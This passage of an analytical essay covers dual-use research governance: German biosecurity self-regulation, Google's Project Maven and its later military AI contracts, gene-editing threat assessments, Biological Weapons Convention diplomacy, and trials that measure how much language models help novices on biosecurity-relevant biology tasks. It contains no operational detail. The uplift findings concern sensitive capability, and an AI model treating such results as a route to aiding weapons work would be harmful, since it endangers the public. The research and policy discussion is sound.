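Shortly before Edwards wrote his 2014 article, the German Ethics Council recommended a law to define potentially dangerous research and a central committee to which scientists would report before starting certain work. Edwards saw these proposals as a stark contrast to the mostly voluntary measures elsewhere. *Securing a Risky Future* (Opper, 2026), a University of Hamburg dissertation, explains why Germany chose to let scientists govern themselves instead.

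A few months before the Ethics Council reported, Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences had published their own report. They argued that science moves too fast for legislation, that the constitution protects freedom of research, and that researchers understand their own work best. The council replied, in effect, that society is entitled to a say because the benefits of research are uncertain and unevenly shared. After parliamentary hearings in 2015, the scientists' view prevailed. Researchers assess their own projects with advice from their institutions' ethics committees, and the funder can make grants conditional on a review.

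Opper compared German and American reports from 2004 to 2010 and found similar thinking in both. Once people treat the danger as a risk to assess project by project, the researchers who know the projects become the natural authorities. Edwards says something similar about local review. Opper also found that nearly everyone in Germany's small expert community regarded such research as a security problem, although bioterrorism had never been a major topic there. This fits Edwards's account of concerns spreading from the United States.

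Opper contrasts Germany's relaxed approach with new laws and oversight bodies in the United States, while Edwards stresses how voluntary American policy was. They differ largely because they were looking at different things. American law on dangerous pathogens had become stricter after 2001, but synthetic biology as a field got mostly guidance.

Opper had planned to observe and interview biosecurity experts but had to rely on documents because of the pandemic, and documents are better at showing what people argued than why they won. Opper mentions a suspicion that the academy expected the Ethics Council to call for a law and published early to prevent one. If so, ordinary lobbying by a powerful institution contributed a good deal to the outcome, which would fit Edwards's explanation at least as well as Opper's.

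## What the argument means for innovators, states and treaties, with gene editing and AI as examples

German scientists kept the right to judge the dangers of their own work. In his 2019 book, Edwards doubts how much that kind of judgement can achieve. He extends his argument to governments and to the international bodies that try to restrain them, and describes a different dilemma for each.

### Innovators and Project Maven

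An invention can do both good and harm, so its creators seem to have conflicting duties. In *Synthetic Biology and the Dilemmas of Innovation*, Edwards (2019) applies this dilemma both to creators and to people who "facilitate creation", who presumably include funders and employers. New scientific communities try to adopt their own ethical norms, but this is hard when members and outsiders have competing visions of the field.

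His first extended example in the book is about AI. The US Department of Defense had more drone footage than its analysts could easily sort, so through Project Maven it hired Google to write software that would automate part of the work. Google's leaders assured staff that the project would not develop technology directly involved in targeted killing. Some employees resigned anyway, and about 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise not to build warfare technology. Edwards dates the letter to April 2017, almost certainly by mistake. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported on 4 April 2018 that it was circulating inside Google with more than 3,100 signatures.

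Google announced its response that June (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). The original version of its *AI Principles* listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

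Edwards calls this aspiration admirable but doubts that anyone can live up to it. After decades, people still disagree about whether the motor car, plastics and nuclear weapons have done more good than harm. He is also unhappy with an article in *Nature* that advised AI researchers to keep working with the military and oppose unethical or stupid proposals as they came up, because this again leaves everything to the innovator's judgement.

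His larger objection is that arguing about what inventors should foresee can lead people to accept the existing systems of investment and oversight without examining them. One of the employees who resigned started a petition to rename a Google conference room after Clara Immerwahr, a chemist who killed herself after an argument with her husband, Fritz Haber, about his work on German chemical weapons. Edwards understands the appeal of such stories, but after Google's engineers refused to write the software, the Department of Defense still wanted it and had the money to pay for it. He expected market competition to produce another supplier.

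The protest did have an effect, since Google gave up the contract and its pledge on weapons lasted more than six years. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reports that the company removed its list of forbidden applications in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was global competition to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. Google retained its promise to weigh benefits against risks, which was the part Edwards had doubted.

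In 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". When news of the deal leaked, about 600 employees signed a letter against it, later rising to about a thousand, but Google did not back down. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former employee who had resigned over Project Maven and thought that staff now had less influence. Layoffs had weakened their position, and after the earlier protest Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff could use to organise. Five other companies had accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left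 Google DeepMind in October over its military contracts.

These events support Edwards's objection better than his own example did. The employees of 2026 had much the same reasons as those of 2018, but they faced a weaker job market, more willing competitors and a customer prepared to punish refusal. Judging only the engineers' consciences would miss most of the explanation. Still, somebody has to object before an institution changes course, and Edwards says little when discussing Google about who else would have objected.

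### States and gene editing

Governments pay for research partly to make their countries safer, but the results can also make those countries less safe. Edwards (2019), in *Synthetic Biology and the Dilemmas of Innovation Governance*, describes the resulting conflict between exploiting a technology and being cautious about it. Countries manage this conflict in different ways, and new fields make it harder to manage because they raise questions that existing experts and risk-management systems can't handle.

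Gene editing is a good case for testing Edwards's argument, though the application is not his. The CRISPR technique lets researchers cut and change DNA more easily than older methods did. In February 2016 the US intelligence community included gene editing in its annual assessment of worldwide threats, citing the low cost and wide availability of the basic ingredients. *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare* (Gronlund, 2018) reports that it did so again in 2017 and 2022.

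James Revill, who has written with Edwards on dual use, replied in The Conversation in 2017 that the security implications of CRISPR were "probably modest" at that point. Terrorists had easier and cruder methods, and anyone who edited a pathogen would still need other skills to grow and spread it, which put such weapons beyond most terrorist groups. But Revill didn't think anyone could ignore CRISPR's possible role in a future state programme. He also mentioned a worry that gene-editing research by defence organisations could send the wrong signal to other governments.

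Piers Millett, a former deputy head of the Biological Weapons Convention's staff at the United Nations, told Gronlund that he had expected the list to include biotechnology in general and could not see why the agencies had picked out one tool. He thought gene editing mainly made it faster, cheaper and more reliable to do things that were already possible. He expected the most likely attackers to have few resources and do little damage, and thought any advanced misuse of gene editing would most likely come from a state.

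Edwards's concepts help explain what the American warning left out. By stressing low cost and easy access, the agencies directed attention to people who did not yet have the technology and away from governments, which already did. Intelligence agencies watch foreign threats, so nobody would expect them to assess how American defence research looks from abroad, and domestic policy on synthetic biology had left out the same question. The concepts are less useful for explaining why the agencies listed gene editing at all. The tools had become cheaper and better, and without a record of how the agencies drafted the assessment, there is no way to tell how much their own habits contributed to the listing.

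States have misread each other's signals before. In Millett's account, Britain investigated biological weapons before the First World War and then stopped, but the Germans knew only that the British had started, and began a programme to keep up. In the Second World War, the Allies wrongly believed that Germany still had a programme, and this fear helped start the American one. Millett recommends openness. After the anthrax letters, some American officials tried to keep foreigners out of biodefence laboratories. He was glad they failed, because foreign scientists who work in a laboratory can vouch for it if another country accuses it of making weapons.

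In March 2022 Edwards and ten other academics proposed a different kind of remedy when they advised the British government on its biological security strategy. In *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022), they pointed out that no national institution led on the subject and recommended a coordinating body. A steering committee would set up working groups on particular technologies or foreign policy aims. The body would encourage security assessment throughout research projects, scan regularly for new developments, and expand education for scientists. They also wanted the government to assess risks at the earliest stage of buying new technology, especially for defence, and to hold someone accountable for military systems for as long as they were in use.

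Such a body would watch where a whole field was heading, which Edwards had found that nobody did. The government had already declined to create a national biosecurity centre when a parliamentary committee asked for one. Hobson and colleagues wanted a version that gave academics and civil society more say, and offered to carry out the review on which the government would base it. That gave them an interest in the outcome, which doesn't make the plan a bad one. But a new body would have its own budget and habits, and if Edwards is right about institutions, it would come to prefer the problems it knew how to handle.

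### Treaties and national security

No government can protect itself from a dangerous technology if other countries develop it without limits. In *Synthetic Biology and Dilemmas of Insecurity*, Edwards (2019) argues that national security increasingly depends on managing technology globally, yet governments still bring national priorities to negotiations. This limits the kinds of concern UN bodies can deal with.

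The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious treaty on which to test the argument. Millett contrasts its four pages with the roughly 200 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an organisation and inspectors to enforce it. If one state suspects another of making biological weapons, it can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. The treaty also allows defensive research, and Millett told Gronlund that a government can use such research to learn a good deal of what it would need to know to make a weapon.

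The treaty's members have also found it hard to keep up with science. At their conference in 2016, most supported more regular reviews of new research, but they could not agree on a further programme of work. Almost a decade later, they were still trying to set up a mechanism for such reviews. A working group moved from general discussion to drafting in 2025, but according to SIPRI, disputes over procedure kept it from adopting a final report that year.

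The group met again in August 2026 and made progress on how often a science mechanism would report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), but members remained divided over trade. Some wanted easier access to biological materials, equipment and expertise for peaceful use, while others wanted to protect their right to refuse transfers that could help someone make weapons. After that session, the group had five days of negotiation left to finish recommendations on seven subjects, including verification, for a review conference in 2027.

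The dispute over trade fits Edwards's account well, since each side is defending a national interest in the same goods. The slow progress on science reviews fits it less well, because most states have favoured better reviews for years. A body that works by consensus can stall over procedure even when few members object to the substance.

In September 2025 Donald Trump told the United Nations that AI could help enforce the ban on biological weapons. The Telegraph's podcast episode *How AI is supercharging bioweapons*, with Edwards as a guest, starts from that proposal. SIPRI reports that the United States then invited other countries to join an American-led initiative on using AI for verification. The offer was unexpected because the United States had ended earlier negotiations on verification by withdrawing from them. AI may help analysts sort evidence, but governments would still have to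 agree on what to disclose and whom to let into their laboratories, and they have never managed to do so.

Most of this diplomacy concerns how to enforce the ban. In *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence* (2015), Edwards asks why biological weapons should be banned at all, a question he thinks specialists have neglected. He was replying to Seth Baum, who had considered whether non-contagious biological weapons might replace some nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Baum was worried about nuclear winter, the severe cooling of the climate that could follow a nuclear war, and even a repugnant weapon might seem less bad than that.

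Edwards called Baum's article a provocative thought experiment and defended Baum against readers who took it for an attack on the convention. But he was not persuaded, because the convention bans biological weapons in all circumstances and weakening it could affect other treaties. He also saw little sense in recommending another form of deterrence when nobody could offer a scientifically sound comparison of the risks and benefits. He warned that the qualities that make biological weapons abominable may be part of their appeal.

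This does not show that biological deterrence would fail. Edwards left the technical criticism to colleagues and put the burden of proof on Baum, which is reasonable when someone questions a ban that nearly every country has accepted. He was less convincing when he complained that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had published a version of the argument without labelling it as controversial. By his own theory, arms control specialists have habits and preferred tools, like any other community. From their "almost allergic response", as he called it, we can infer that they thought Baum had started from the wrong problem, but not whether he was wrong.

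### AI and biological weapons

The disagreement over gene editing has recurred more sharply over AI. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare. Both have long experience of American policy on such weapons. They attribute the problem partly to what Edwards would call scenario heuristics, or reasoning from what is possible, and partly to the US government having closed or shrunk many of the offices and forums where specialists used to test such scenarios.

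They concede that the concerns about AI "may be valid", but say that these should not displace existing threats until the government has a proper threat assessment. Their evidence that any displacement has happened is thin. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for twenty years, a trend that began long before the concerns about AI, and they attribute the closures to cuts and reorganisation. They are more convincing when they say that a government with fewer specialists is worse at judging which scenarios are serious.

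Whether AI raises the risk is partly a question for experiments. Researchers disagreed sharply about it in 2025. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Peppin and colleagues thought specialised AI tools for biology were unlikely to add to real-world risk, while Brent and McKelvey thought AI was highly likely to significantly help people who wanted chemical or biological weapons. It also reports Peppin and colleagues' complaint that there were few sound models of the risk.

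Since then, researchers have begun to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

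*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work in synthetic biology. Most earlier studies of this kind were short or had no more than ten participants. The models available in mid-2025 did not improve the novices' performance. An obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which participants at the 2014 London meeting had also debated.

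*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on the transcripts. The models had often given the novices wrong advice, and models from 2026 were more accurate, so the failure in 2025 is weak evidence about what a novice could do now. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience to keep people from causing harm. But better advice does not necessarily lead to better laboratory work, and only a new trial with current models would show how much of the gap has closed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis.

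Framing can't explain these results away. Arnold and Mauroni ask for evidence beyond proof of concept, and on computer-based tasks they now have some.

Framing may explain why researchers have mostly tested novices. The familiar fear is de-skilling, and trials with novices are a sensible way to measure it, but they cannot measure what AI does for a trained scientist or a government laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five worrying uses of its Claude models in biology. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the users were scientists, that the company blocked them voluntarily, and that there were no legal safeguards to fall back on. Five cases chosen by one company are weak evidence of how common such use is, but they suggest that researchers should not focus only on novices.

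A test of capability also cannot show whether anyone will try to build a weapon. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2026) separate capability from intent. After a year-long study, they conclude that AI has not yet revolutionised the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though the threat needs careful attention. Evidence about intent has to come from intelligence work and records of past attempts. The University of Maryland has a database of attempts by violent groups to use such weapons, but the US government stopped funding it in 2024, and Arnold and Mauroni report that the team can no longer afford to maintain it.
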